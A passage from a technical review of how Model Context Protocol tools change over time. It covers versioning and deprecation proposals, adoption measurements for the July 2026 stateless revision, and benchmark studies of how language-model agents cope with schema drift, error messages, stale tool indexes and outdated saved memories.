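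SEP-1575 would give individual tools semantic version numbers, so that `search` could move from 2.3.1 to 3.0.0 while the other tools on the server kept theirs. SEP-1766 would require servers to publish a SHA-256 digest, a kind of fingerprint, for every tool, according to the summary in MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026). A version number expresses the provider's judgement about compatibility, which the Maven studies found is often wrong. A digest doesn't depend on that judgement, but it shows only that something has changed, which could be a corrected comma or a new unit of currency.

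The specification contains neither idea so far. MCProspero described both proposals as active in March 2026. SEP-1766 was still open on 1 May, when the MCP Hangar team, which makes software for monitoring and controlling MCP traffic, decided to implement it without waiting. The team thought outright rejection was unlikely. MCP's index of 26 November lists neither proposal as accepted or final. Under MCP's rules, a proposal without a sponsor after 180 days becomes dormant and its pull request is closed, which may have happened to both. A dormant proposal can return if it finds a sponsor.

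*MCP Server Versioning and Backwards Compatibility* reported in May on a more modest idea that needs no new field. Guidance under discussion in the project's issue tracker would have providers keep tool names stable across minor versions and raise the major version when they make a breaking change to a tool's schema.

### A deprecation policy for the protocol

The maintainers have made more progress with the protocol's own features. *Specification Feature Lifecycle and Deprecation Policy* (SEP-2596; Delimarsky, 2026), which is now final, puts every feature of the core specification into one of three states: active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature must stay in the specification for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that first marks it as deprecated. The maintainers can shorten this to ninety days if the feature poses an active security risk that can't be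 fixed in place.

A proposal that deprecates a feature must document how to migrate or state that no migration is necessary. The official libraries in the top support tier must then mark the corresponding functions as deprecated, and should print a warning when a program uses them. Removal is never automatic, so a feature can stay deprecated for much longer than a year.

Delimarsky argued for fixed rules mainly because earlier removals had followed none. The maintainers added batching, which let a client send several requests in one message, in March 2025 and removed it in the next revision that June, without a deprecation period. Developers also couldn't tell whether "deprecated" and "soft-deprecated" meant different things. Large implementers, however, complained at a maintainer meeting that supporting old revisions indefinitely was "corrosive tech debt", as the proposal records. Twelve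 months is a compromise between these complaints. It leaves time for about two releases at the six-month pace the maintainers were discussing.

The July revision deprecated features including Roots, Sampling and Logging, which will keep working until at least July 2027. The deprecation policy covers protocol messages, capabilities, transports and schema types, but not the tools that servers offer. API Evangelist writes that "you cannot deprecate a tool." The provider of `search` could therefore remove it tomorrow without breaking any MCP rule.

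### The July 2026 revision as a test

The same release that adopted the policy also made the protocol's largest breaking change to date. Until then, a client opened a connection with an `initialize` request, and the server could return a session identifier that the client had to attach to every later request. This tied the client to the copy of the server that had issued the identifier (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The July revision removed the handshake and the session. Each request now contains everything needed to process it, so an operator can run many copies of a server and let any of them answer. Model Context Protocol (2026) lists this among developers' most frequent requests.

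Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026) states that a client and a server can't work together if one supports only the old protocol and the other supports only the new one. The connection works if either side supports both. A server can support both at a single address. pgEdge, a database company, does so by checking whether each request follows the old or new protocol, and it didn't have to remove anything to adopt the new revision.

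Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, measured how far servers had moved to the new protocol. They randomly selected 1,000 entries with a usable remote address from the official registry's October snapshot. They contacted each address on 24 October and again on 24 November, once with the new protocol's `server/discover` request and once with the old handshake. They didn't log in or call any tools.

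| What the address revealed | October | November |
|---|---|---|
| Old protocol only | 499 | 400 |
| Both protocols | 98 | 123 |
| New protocol only | 29 | 26 |
| Nothing without a login | 292 | 275 |
| Unreachable | 40 | 119 |
| Other response | 42 | 57 |

Among the entries whose protocol the researchers could observe, the share that showed only the old one fell from 79.7% (499 of 626) to 72.9% (400 of 549). Five previously unobservable entries joined this old-only category and 104 left it, but only 27 of those that left had visibly begun to support both protocols. The other 77 became impossible to observe, including 46 on a single host whose encrypted connections failed in November. Without that host, the October share would have been 78.1%.

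The 422 entries that supported only the old protocol in October and were observable on both dates are therefore a better base for measuring movement. Of these, 27 (6.4%) moved, and none dropped the old protocol.

Even this figure depends on one domain, which accounts for 16 of the 27. Those 16 entries use different subdomains but changed in the same way within the same month, which suggests one operator's decision more than sixteen separate ones. Without that domain, 11 of 406 entries changed, or 2.7%. To allow for such dependence, Wang and colleagues grouped the entries into 685 clusters by the last two parts of their hostnames, then drew whole clusters at random 10,000 times and recalculated the share each time. This gave a 95% interval of 1.6% to 16.4%, compared with 4.4% to 9.1% when every entry is treated as independent. They added this analysis after seeing the November results. The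 clusters are also only a rough guide to ownership, since unrelated customers of a hosting company can share a domain.

Some of the 27 may not have moved. In October, 17 of them, including all 16 from the large domain, required a login for the new request but answered the old handshake without one. The study classed them as old-only, but they may already have supported the new protocol behind the login. If all entries that responded this way are excluded, 10 of 386 moved (2.6%).

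The unobservable entries, 374 in October and 451 in November, add even more uncertainty. The old-only share of the whole panel in November would be 40% if all 451 supported the new protocol and 85% if all of them supported only the old one. Servers that require a login could well be commercial services with full-time staff, which might update sooner than hobby projects, but the panel can't show whether they do.

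Most observable servers had not adopted the new protocol four months after its release. Their operators have little reason to hurry, because the specification sets no date for retiring the old revisions and clients can support both old and new. Many servers had not kept up with earlier revisions either. Of the 523 that completed the old handshake in November, 185 answered with a revision older than November 2025, including 17 that answered with the original revision from November 2024.

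The client libraries make it even easier to delay moving to the new protocol. In the official TypeScript library, a client begins with the old handshake unless the developer opts in to the new protocol, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. In the November panel, a client with that default could have opened a connection to 523 of the 549 observable servers, while a client that supported only the new protocol could have reached 149.

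This seems to have caused little disruption for a breaking change, although the panel didn't measure client-side failures. Clients and servers can find out which revisions the other supports, and an old client can keep using an old server for as long as both exist. Tools have neither advantage, so when the provider changes `search`, a caller can't ask for last month's version unless the provider has arranged for that separately.

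### What providers can do on their own

The simplest way to version a tool is to put the version in its name. The specification's examples of valid names include `DATA_EXPORT_v2`, and the invoice company could publish `search_v2` next to `search`. Existing scripts, saved prompts and approvals keep working because they refer to the old name. But the provider must maintain two handlers, and the model has to choose between two tools with almost the same description. Each extra definition takes up space in the prompt, and longer tool lists can make models choose worse.

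Providers can avoid a second tool by only adding to the existing one. Kistler advises against removing or renaming tools and their parameters. API Evangelist's FAQ also treats tool names as permanent, never to be reused for different behaviour, and recommends keeping a description's meaning stable when improving its wording. Under this policy, providers must keep a badly named argument permanently, which Krouse hoped MCP would let them avoid. Definitions also tend to grow. If the company added `max_results` and kept `limit`, it would have to explain both and decide what happens when a call sets them to different values.

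A support window limits how many old versions accumulate. GitLab, a software development platform, planned in *Establish a versioning system for MCP tools* to support the current version and the one before it, with the first versioned tools due in GitLab 18.6. A proposed code change, *Introduce MCP tool versioning*, was meant to let GitLab release and deprecate tools safely, but it left requesting tools by version to a later change. These documents show what GitLab intended, but not what users of 18.6 received or how well the two-version policy works.

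Such a window means the provider maintains at most two versions, but it doesn't guarantee callers any particular amount of time to migrate. If the company releases `search` 3 in March and `search` 4 in April, a script written for version 2 stops working in April, a month after version 3 appeared. A minimum period, like the twelve months in SEP-2596, would be more useful to the script's maintainer.

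For a tool that only needs a new name, an alias takes less work than a second version. *MCP Tool Deprecation* (tianpan.co, 2026) gives the example of a provider renaming `get_user_email` to `lookup_contact`. The server lists both names, and the old tool's handler is one line that forwards the call to the new tool. The old tool must keep the same arguments or accept a broader set. The post recommends keeping both names for at least one model generation or one client update cycle, whichever is longer.

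It also recommends removing the old name once weekly calls have stayed below a chosen threshold for two consecutive weeks, rather than on a fixed date. This is sensible for busy tools, since it protects callers the provider would otherwise forget, but it can fail for important tools that are rarely used. A script that fetches invoices at the end of each quarter makes no calls for almost three months, so the tool it needs could be removed after two quiet weeks. Traffic may also never fall far enough, because a model that sees both names can keep choosing the old one, so the old tool's description should point to its successor. A provider could also stop listing the old name while still answering calls to it. This would shorten the list, but calls would fail with any host that rejects names missing from its current copy of the list.

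Versioned addresses keep old and new tools in separate lists. mctx's *App Versioning* describes a hosting service where the user can connect to an exact server version, the newest release within a major or minor version, or the latest release. The service includes the version it selected in its response. A caller who chooses an exact version is protected from changes in later releases but must change the address to get improvements. The host must also keep old programs running, including any security flaws in them. Other providers decline to take on that work. EDITED, for example, tells its customers that they can't tie its hosted server to a specific build.

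## How well models adapt when they can see the new definition

Under MCP, the model does most of the adapting when a tool changes. It can read the current definition before making a call, or it can read the error message after the server rejects a call and try again. Either is usually enough when the provider of `search` renames the `query` parameter to `text`.

Most experiments on changing tools give the model the current definitions, which is the situation Krouse had in mind when he argued against stable interfaces. An agent that never receives the new definition can rely only on the error message, and some changes produce no error.

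### An experiment with 123 changing servers

Liu and colleagues turned the edits they had found in npm packages into a test for agents. They collected 123 MCP servers with 1,272 tools, excluding servers that needed a key for an outside service. DeepSeek-Chat, a language model, wrote tasks that each required several servers. The team dropped tasks that looked unsolvable or contrived and tried out the rest with agents, which left 201. On average, a task gives the model about 26 tools and takes four or five calls.

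Many old versions of real servers no longer run, so Claude Opus 4.5 produced new versions by rewriting the source code, one edit per round. It chose among eleven kinds of edit:

- Four change whole tools: add one, replace one, remove one and give its job to another, or add one and reword the descriptions of related tools.
- Four change parameters: add optional ones, alter their constraints or types, remove them, or add and remove them while updating the tool's description.
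- Three change only the wording: of the tool's description, of its parameters' descriptions, or of both.

Each agent attempted the tasks with the original servers, after three rounds of edits to them, and again after five. It always received the current definitions for a fixed set of servers, so it never had to search a directory for the right server. DeepSeek-Chat gave each run two scores from 1 to 10, using a method from *MCP-Bench* (2025), a benchmark whose servers don't change. The scores measure how much of the task the agent fulfilled and how well it planned, judged mainly by how few calls it wasted.

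Liu's team meant the edits to be backward compatible. They instructed Opus to preserve the server's original functions, and ran generated test calls after each edit to check that the tools worked. Six of the eleven kinds of edit are compatible in the strict sense that an agent repeating its old calls gets the same results as before. This holds when a server gains a tool or an optional parameter, or when only its wording changes. It doesn't hold when a tool is replaced or removed, because a script that calls the old name breaks even though another tool now does the job.

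| Model | Fulfilment, original servers | After 3 rounds | After 5 rounds | Change | Stability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −0.38 | 6.09 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −1.04 | 5.22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −0.99 | 5.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (thinking) | 6.40 | 6.13 | 5.72 | −0.68 | 4.52 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +0.11 | 4.45 |
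| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −0.96 | 4.32 |
| o3 | 5.79 | 5.23 | 5.07 | −0.72 | 4.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.73 | 5.20 | 4.96 | −0.77 | 3.84 |
| GPT-4o | 5.24 | 5.03 | 4.43 | −0.81 | 3.80 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 4.46 | 4.55 | 4.13 | −0.33 | 3.78 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +0.09 | 3.56 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 3.38 | 3.21 | 3.41 | +0.03 | 3.20 |

Nine of the twelve models did worse after five rounds of edits. GPT-5.4 fell from 7.23 to 6.24, about where GPT-5.1 started. Liu's team say Llama 3.3 and the smallest Qwen held steady because they were already weak, and a model that fails most of a task has little room to get worse. That doesn't explain why Gemma 4 stayed level while GPT-4o, which had a similar starting score, fell by 0.81.

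Each score averages five evaluations. The published variances imply a standard error of about 0.2 for the difference between the first and last columns, for both GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4's loss is about five times the standard error, so it is clearly real. Opus 4.6's loss is only about twice the standard error, so its true loss may be very small.

The stability score, which the paper calls the Evolutionary Competency Score (ECS), takes the mean μ of a model's three fulfilment scores on a task and subtracts their standard deviation σ. It then averages the result over the set U of all tasks:

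ECS = (1/|U|) × Σ (μ_u − σ_u)

In the paper's worked example, converted to the ten-point scale, a model scores 9, 5 and 9 across the three stages of a task. Subtracting the standard deviation (2.31) from the mean (7.67) gives a task score of 5.36. A model that scores 8 at every stage gets 8. The formula ignores the order of the stages, so a model that improves from 5 to 9 after the first edits and stays there also gets 5.36.

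### Compatible edits that misled the agent

In one task, the user wants the agent to add the morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai to a travel plan in a file. With the original server, the agent passed the two city names to a tool called `get-tickets`, received every train between the cities, and got a perfect score. An edit then added a note to the description of the `fromStation` parameter that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes, searched only between one station in each city, and missed the other trains. Its score fell to 5, although the original call with city names would still have worked.

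In a similar task, `get-tickets` had two new optional parameters, `minPrice` and `maxPrice`. GPT-5.4 set both to 0, found no trains, and repeated the mistake. It scored 4 instead of 10.

A script written for the original server would have kept working after both edits, because it wouldn't have read the new text. Rereading caused the failure here, although Krouse and Lane both treat it as protecting an agent from changes.

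The paper's third case is less convincing. After an edit to the description of a web-fetching tool, Claude Sonnet 4.6 put two invalid parameters in a search URL, got no results, and published a list of papers from 2023 instead of the latest five. Liu's team blame the new description, but it only mentioned "configurable request body support", and the agent might have written a different URL on a second run even with the same description.

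After the edits, GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models more often made unhelpful calls or drew the wrong conclusion from a result. These errors in planning and interpretation each rose by about a third, while malformed calls and wrong choices of tool hardly increased. (The paper gives the increases as 34.1% and 35.6%, but its introduction and results section swap the two figures.)

Adding a tool lowered task fulfilment the most, by 0.96 points. Adding a tool and rewording its neighbours lowered it by 0.90, and rewriting a tool's description by 0.81. Removing a tool (−0.13), removing parameters (+0.08) and replacing a tool (+0.10) made little difference. The other five kinds of edit all lowered the score. Semantic versioning ranks these changes in almost the opposite order, since removing a tool requires a major version and rewording a description requires at most a patch.

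The ranking of the edits is more reliable than the sizes of their estimated effects. When several edits affected a server, Liu's team divided the change in score evenly among them, so a harmless edit was assigned part of the drop that a harmful one caused. The three models lost 0.80 points on average after all five rounds, so adding a single tool can't usually have lowered the score by 0.96.

The design may also exaggerate the overall losses, because Liu's team wrote and tested the tasks on the original servers, which gives those servers an advantage over any other version. The team also ran 86 tasks on current servers and on 50 real historical versions. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones, Sonnet 4.6 scored 7.33 and 6.47, and Opus 4.6 scored 7.40 and 7.10. The team take this as confirmation that real changes cause the same trouble, but the scores show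 only that agents do worse with tools other than the ones the tasks were designed around. They don't show that updates lower performance, since the models did better on the newer versions.

The judge's instructions may also exaggerate the change. One passage counts a goal as met even if the agent took a redundant path, but another gives no credit for a correctly completed part that includes one redundant call. An agent that tries out a new tool before finishing the job could therefore lose points for fulfilment as well as for planning. Three human experts ranked the runs of each task in much the same order as DeepSeek-Chat, with average rank correlations of 0.73 to 0.85, which supports the direction of the change more than its size.

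Software around the model can recover some of the loss. On the servers with five rounds of edits, GPT-5.4's score rose from 6.24 to 6.60 with a module for reflecting on its mistakes, to 6.52 with explicit planning, and to 6.71 with a memory of earlier workflows. Liu's team tested these modules only on the edited servers, so they may improve performance on tasks generally rather than help the model adapt to changes.

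### Single calls and one extra tool

Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026), in *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, tested each kind of edit separately. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 300 requests from the benchmark DICE-BENCH that each required a single call to one tool. They measured how often the model's call matched the expected one before and after each edit.

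| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed or reordered arguments | 0.767 | 0.760 | 0.007 |
| Outdated examples or marketing language in the description | 0.760 | 0.747 | 0.013 |
| One extra tool with a similar description | 0.757 | 0.710 | 0.047 |
| All three | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.050 |

Out of 300 requests, the model got two fewer right with renamed arguments, four fewer with altered descriptions, and fourteen fewer with the extra tool. Accuracy with the unchanged definitions varied by three requests between runs, so only the extra tool had an effect clearly larger than the noise. The result for renamed arguments supports the one point on which Krouse and Lane agree, that even a small model uses the new name if it can see it.

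Each request originally came with one tool, so the model could not pick the wrong one until the extra tool was added.

The three researchers designed these changes themselves. To see whether the changes were realistic, they compared them with eleven entries in the official changelogs of Notion and Stripe. Six entries matched, three were close, and two were larger restructurings that the experiment doesn't cover.

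### How tools interfere with each other

Microsoft's 2025 article *Tool-space interference in the MCP era* describes the same problem on a larger scale. Tool-space interference occurs when tools that are reasonable on their own make an agent less effective together, for example through longer sequences of calls, higher costs or failed tasks. Microsoft's example is a group of agents that can already use GitHub through a web browser and the command line. If a developer also connects GitHub's MCP server, the agents have three ways to do each job and must choose between them at every step. The tools' states can also differ, since changing the branch in the browser doesn't change it on the command line.

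Microsoft surveyed 1,470 MCP servers. Most had four tools or fewer, but the largest had 256 and the next ten had more than 100 each. At the time, OpenAI advised developers to aim for fewer than 20 tools at once. In the survey, 775 tools shared a name with a tool on another server. The most common name was `search`, on 32 servers. Some software won't load two tools with the same name, while Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, adds a prefix to distinguish them.

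A prefix prevents the collision, but the model must still decide which `search` to use. If a user connects an accounting server that also searches invoices, the model may start to use that one or alternate between the two, so the invoice company can lose calls without changing anything. Neither company has broken its contract. A contract between one provider and its callers can't prevent this, because the host or the user decides which tools appear together.

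### Why the experiments disagree about descriptions

Liu's team and Chattopadhyay's team both found that adding a tool was the most harmful change. One team found that altering descriptions caused nearly as large a loss, while the other found almost no loss.

The two teams made very different edits. Chattopadhyay's team added an outdated example or some advertising to a description but left the correct argument names in the schema beside it. Liu's team had Opus rewrite descriptions, with a general instruction to make the largest changes the server's purpose allowed. Such a rewrite can suggest a different way of doing the job, as the remark about station codes did.

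A description also helps the model choose a tool, an effect that can't appear in a test with only one tool. In Liu's tasks, the model had about 26 tools to choose from, and rewording a description could make any of them look more or less suitable.

Longer tasks give errors more chances to occur. If an altered description caused errors in 1.3% of calls, and the calls were independent, about 5.6% of tasks with 4.37 calls would contain at least one error. In practice, errors also carry over from one call to the next. Chattopadhyay's team checked a single call against the expected one, so they could not observe an agent wasting five more calls after an error.

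Stronger models, unexpectedly, seem to lose more. Qwen3.5-9B, which was in both experiments, lost nothing in Liu's test. The loss of 0.81 comes from GPT-5.4 and the two Claude 4.6 models. These can complete more of a long task, so they have more to lose, and they may also be more inclined to act on a new hint in a description. A provider whose tool answers one-step requests can probably reword the description without much risk. If capable agents use the tool in longer workflows, the provider has reason to test a new description before publishing it.

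### Repairing a rejected call

Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tested how well a model corrects a faulty call. Their program, SchemaShield-Lite, works as follows.

1. The model writes a call from the current definitions.
2. A validator checks the tool's name, the required arguments and the structure of the call.
3. If the check fails, the validator lists the specific errors.
4. If the call doesn't name a tool, the program asks the model to choose again among the tools it can see.
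5. The model receives the conversation, a compact version of the tool's definition, its own faulty call and the list of errors. It then makes one corrected call to that tool.

The team tested this on 200 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), with more severe changes that included three extra tools. Accuracy with the changed definitions rose from 0.580 to 0.805. In a separate run, the team compared the program with simpler remedies.

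| Remedy | DICE-300 | BFCL-200 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.713 | 0.590 |
| Send the same prompt again | 0.727 | 0.610 |
| Say that the call was invalid and list the tools | 0.753 | 0.625 |
| SchemaShield-Lite | 0.813 | 0.795 |

Resending the same prompt is a weak remedy, particularly because the team had set the model to vary its answers as little as possible. Listing the tools gives the model some new information, but the model still has to guess what was wrong with its call.

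Some of the improvement comes from fixing errors that the changes did not cause. In the main run, the program corrected 45 of the 200 BFCL requests, including 12 that the model had got wrong even with the original definitions. The program intervened in 32% of requests and increased the number of tokens by 47%. In a later run, it added an average of about 3.5 seconds per request.

How well the repair works also depends on the model. On the same 200 requests, it raised the larger Qwen3.5-35B's accuracy from 0.635 to 0.845, but Llama 4 Scout's only from 0.635 to 0.665, because Llama often failed to name a tool. The changes lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy only from 0.865 to 0.840, and the program brought it back to 0.860, a gain too small to distinguish from chance.

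The method works well for Qwen3.5-9B because that model's failures are easy to detect. Among the BFCL requests it had answered correctly before the changes, all 45 new failures were invalid or incomplete calls. The stronger models in Liu's experiment failed with calls such as `minPrice: 0, maxPrice: 0`, which satisfies the schema and would pass a validator. Hosts that run small models should gain most from validation and repair, while those that run stronger models would need to check whether the result makes sense.

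### What the error message contains

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) varied the message that a model receives after a rejection. Models played 50 short text adventures, with at most four attempts at each. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B won 14 games when told only that a command was not admissible. It won 18 when the message also quoted the faulty command and gave its position, and 36 when the message listed the permitted commands as well. Giving the same information in ordinary prose instead of JSON worked about as well (35 wins). In a subset of 15 games, raising the limit from four attempts to eight brought no extra wins when the model was told only that the command was not admissible.

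*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) found much less benefit from better messages. In that study, models wrote queries for a graph database, and elaborate advice based on the database's schema raised accuracy by only about one point over the raw error message. The benefit was probably smaller because a raw database error often indicates which part of the query failed, while "not admissible" gives no detail about the failure.

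When a call uses an argument's old name, the server can easily return a useful message because it already has the current schema. "Unknown argument `query`; this tool requires `text`" is enough for the model to correct the call. Many servers return less helpful messages. One tool in Microsoft's survey failed with the message "error: job", and another returned "retry with 0 or fewer IDs". GPT-4.1 judged that 3,536 of the 5,983 results that servers had not marked as errors did describe errors. Many of these calls may have failed only because the survey had no login, but the servers should still have marked the failures. A host that relies on the error flag would have treated them all as successes.

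Where the error message appears in the conversation can also matter. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested 13 open models, moving the error and advice around the conversation without changing the text. They then built a version that leaves the failed call in place and adds a new message after it, explaining the failure and advising whether to retry, correct the call or stop. On ToolMaze, a benchmark of tool failures, this raised success after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. On a second benchmark, which mixes visible failures with silently corrupted data, there was no measurable gain. A host that knew the exact kind of fault did better still, so providers could help by including a machine-readable error type in the contract.

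Even then, models can't always correct errors. *Bench2Robust* (Chen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) made tools fail or return corrupted data in up to 40% of calls, using nine kinds of fault, including schema errors. Success fell in 69 of 70 combinations of model and task set, by as much as 46.7 points. The test was deliberately severe, and the tools' definitions never changed, so the models couldn't recover by reading a new one.

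### What is known about newer models

The models in Liu's experiment range from GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Newer models scored higher, but they didn't consistently lose a smaller share of their score. GPT-4o lost 15.5%, GPT-5.1 lost 15.3% and GPT-5.4 lost 13.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost 14.4%, more than the 10.6% lost by Sonnet 4.5.

Newer models show a clearer improvement in recovering from errors. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its own mistakes while operating a computer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. These mistakes didn't come from changed tools, so the figures are only indirect evidence of how models handle schema drift.

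*Δτ-Bench* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer generation of models. It covers 42 domains and takes a large collection of tools through six versions, in which tools are renamed, split or merged. Every task remains possible in every version, but the agent has to find the right tools itself, and some descriptions are incomplete or out of date. GPT-5.5 completed 42.3% of the tasks when it ran inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 31.7% without it. Gemini 3.6 Flash completed 41.7% and Claude Sonnet 5 completed 30.0%.

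The model comparison gives one figure per model, not one per version, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty came from the changes. A further test with the older DeepSeek-V3.2 suggests that much of it came from the number of tools. Success rose each time the researchers narrowed the set, first by removing tools from other domains, then by removing tools irrelevant to the task, and finally by keeping only relevant, current tools. Telling the model the best sequence of calls brought no further improvement. The gap between GPT-5.5 with and without Codex also shows how much results depend on the host.

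No published drift test appears to cover the models released since September 2026. The closest evidence is Chen and colleagues' code repair study, which included GPT-5.6-luna, the low-cost version of GPT-5.6. After documented changes to Python, Node.js and SQLite, the model let few wrong repairs through on every test the researchers used. But it had documentation of each change, whereas an MCP server sends its callers only the new definition.

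## When the agent still uses an old definition

A model can adapt to a renamed argument only if it receives the new name. After a provider changes a tool, copies of the old definition remain in places the provider can't update, and some last much longer than the host's cached tool list.

### Where old definitions persist

tianpan.co's *Tool Schema Deprecation* points out that a tool's schema exists both on the server and in the text the model reads. A provider can replace only the server's copy in one step. The model's text includes the tool list, example calls in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and the agent's own earlier calls. Other copies are stored outside the conversation until the agent needs them.

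| Where the old definition persists | What it looks like for `search` | What would refresh it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool list loaded at the start of a session | The definition with `query` | The host fetches the list again, for example after a change notification |
| Conversation so far | Earlier calls that used `query` and worked | A new session, or an error that gives the new name |
| Search index over tools | An entry built from the old definition | The host rebuilds the entry when the definition changes |
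| System prompt | An example call with `query` | A developer edits the prompt |
| Saved procedures and memories | A stored routine for finding invoices | The agent checks the routine against the current definition before reusing it |
| The model's training data | Old calls in public code and documentation | Training on newer data or, until then, current documentation in the prompt |

The model can also receive old and new versions together. According to tianpan.co, an agent that has just called a tool successfully will probably repeat the old argument name after a rename, because its earlier call serves as an example. The post has no measurements, and Chattopadhyay's team found almost no loss when descriptions contained outdated examples or advertising. A long record of successful calls might influence the agent more, but their experiment didn't test that.

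### One renamed argument, three servers

Suppose the invoice company renames `query` to `search_query`, the rename tianpan.co uses as its example. An agent with the old definition calls `search` with `{"query": "Hansen"}`.

| How the server treats `query` | What it searches for | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Rejects it as unknown | Nothing | An error that gives the new name |
| Ignores it and uses an empty default | An empty string | An empty list, marked as a success |
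| Accepts both names | "Hansen" | Hansen's invoices |

The server that ignores `query` might run a handler like this one:

```python
def search(args):
    text = args.get("search_query", "")
    return find_invoices(text) if text else []
```

The handler finds no `search_query`, substitutes an empty string and returns this result:

```json
{
  "resultType": "complete",
  "content": [{ "type": "text", "text": "[]" }],
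  "structuredContent": [],
  "isError": false
}
```

A correct search for a customer without invoices returns the same empty result, so even a strong model would tell the user that Hansen has no invoices. It could discover the problem only by making another call, such as a search for a customer known to have invoices. The provider's monitoring shows no errors either. Conventional web services can fail in the same way, but a developer who sees an empty page may suspect a bug, while a model readily writes a plausible explanation for the empty result.

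This failure happens only if the server was carelessly written to accept calls without `search_query`, since a validator would catch the missing argument if it were required. It also depends on how the search handles an empty string. Some search functions treat it as a match for everything, so the agent would get 20 invoices from assorted customers, which a model would probably notice.

A provider can reject unknown arguments by setting `additionalProperties` to `false` in the input schema. If the error message includes the new name, `search_query`, the model can correct the call in one extra step. But if the host only lets the model send arguments that fit the host's stored schema, the host has to fetch the tool list again before the model can use the new name.

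Accepting both names avoids even the extra step, and tianpan.co recommends starting there. If a call contains both arguments, the server uses `search_query`. The server also logs every call that relies on `query`. The definition marks `query` as deprecated, but the description of `search_query` doesn't mention the old name, to avoid prompting the model to use it. When the log shows almost no calls that rely on `query`, the server starts rejecting them with an explanatory error, and the provider removes `query` after that.

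The post also suggests putting the removal date in the tool's description, but only agents that already have the new definition will see it. The others first learn of the change from the error, unless the server adds a warning to the results of calls that use the old name.

### Search indexes over tools

A host with hundreds of tools can't comfortably fit every definition in the prompt, so it can store them in an index and search for the few that suit each request. If the index is out of date, the model may receive the old definition of `search` and send `query`, as above. The search may also miss a tool because the provider added it recently or because its indexed description no longer matches what it does. The model then never calls the right tool, so no server can return a helpful error.

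*ToolDriftBench* (Paidi and Bonagiri, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting and recovering from stale indexes of MCP tools. In their survey of related work, Chen and colleagues say that it adds, renames and deprecates tools, revises their parameters, and measures how much task success falls, but they don't give the size of the fall.

Bharti's system stores verdicts on the descriptions in the MCP registry. After finding that these verdicts went out of date, he made three changes in July 2026. The system now compares a verdict with the current description each time someone reads the verdict, does not judge a snapshot more than 24 hours old, and regularly rescans the whole catalogue. A tool index could use the same methods. Checking an entry when the host reads it would catch a changed definition, but only a regular scan would find a tool that the index had never contained.

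### Saved procedures and memories

Agents can save a procedure that worked to avoid working it out again. The saved material may be a note, a plan, a piece of code or a tool definition, according to the survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026). The survey also warns that stale memories can be worse than none. Two experiments have measured the damage, one with changed web pages and one with changed data.

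In *SKILL.nb*, El Hattami, Chapados and Pal (2026) had agents save procedures while using GitLab 15 through its web pages, then reuse them on GitLab 18, where the pages had changed. With one memory system, Agent Workflow Memory, the agent completed 34.4% of 180 tasks using its old memories and 48.9% when it started afresh on GitLab 18. With another, ReasoningBank, the figures were 38.9% and 50.0%. Every method that started afresh did better on GitLab 18 than on GitLab 15, so the new version wasn't harder. From the logs, it appears that the old memories contained button identifiers and page positions that no longer applied.

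Part of the gap may instead have arisen because the agents that started afresh appear to have built up new memories as they worked, while the researchers discarded what the other agents had learned at the end of each task. *SKILL.nb* doesn't report how the two memory systems would have done on GitLab 18 with no memory. That comparison matters because, as *Procedural Memory Under Change* (2026) explains, an error that matches an outdated procedure doesn't prove that the procedure caused it. That study compares an agent's original memory with no memory, an adapted instruction and a paraphrase.

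The system that El Hattami and colleagues built did no worse after the move, completing 61.7% of tasks with old procedures and 61.1% when starting afresh. For each step, it stores the goal, written instructions, checks to run before and after, and code where useful. If the code fails its checks, the agent follows the written instructions, and if those fail too, it works from the goal alone. On a harder set of 258 tasks, the full system completed 38.4%, compared with 31.0% using only code and 33.3% using only written instructions. A saved call to `search` could work the same way, with the exact arguments as the code and "find this customer's invoices" as the goal.

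*When Nothing Announces the Change* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) did include agents without memory. Its benchmark uses simulated applications such as a contact list and a payment service. An agent repeats each task six times, and after the third attempt the researchers change the data without telling the agent. For example, a phone number may now belong to a different person, so an agent that relies on its memory of whom to pay sends the money to a stranger.

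After such changes, the accuracy of an agent with ordinary memory fell from 83.4% to 18.4%, while an agent without memory reached 68.9%. The agent with memory acted on the wrong target 143 times, compared with once for the agent without it. These figures show how heavily the agent relied on its notes, but not how often notes go out of date in practice, because the researchers deliberately changed the records that determined each answer.

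Their remedy stores a few read-only checks with each note, along with the results at the time of writing. If f₁ to fᵣ are the checks, v₁ to vᵣ the stored results and W the current state of the applications, the agent may reuse the note only if

f₁(W) = v₁, f₂(W) = v₂, …, fᵣ(W) = vᵣ

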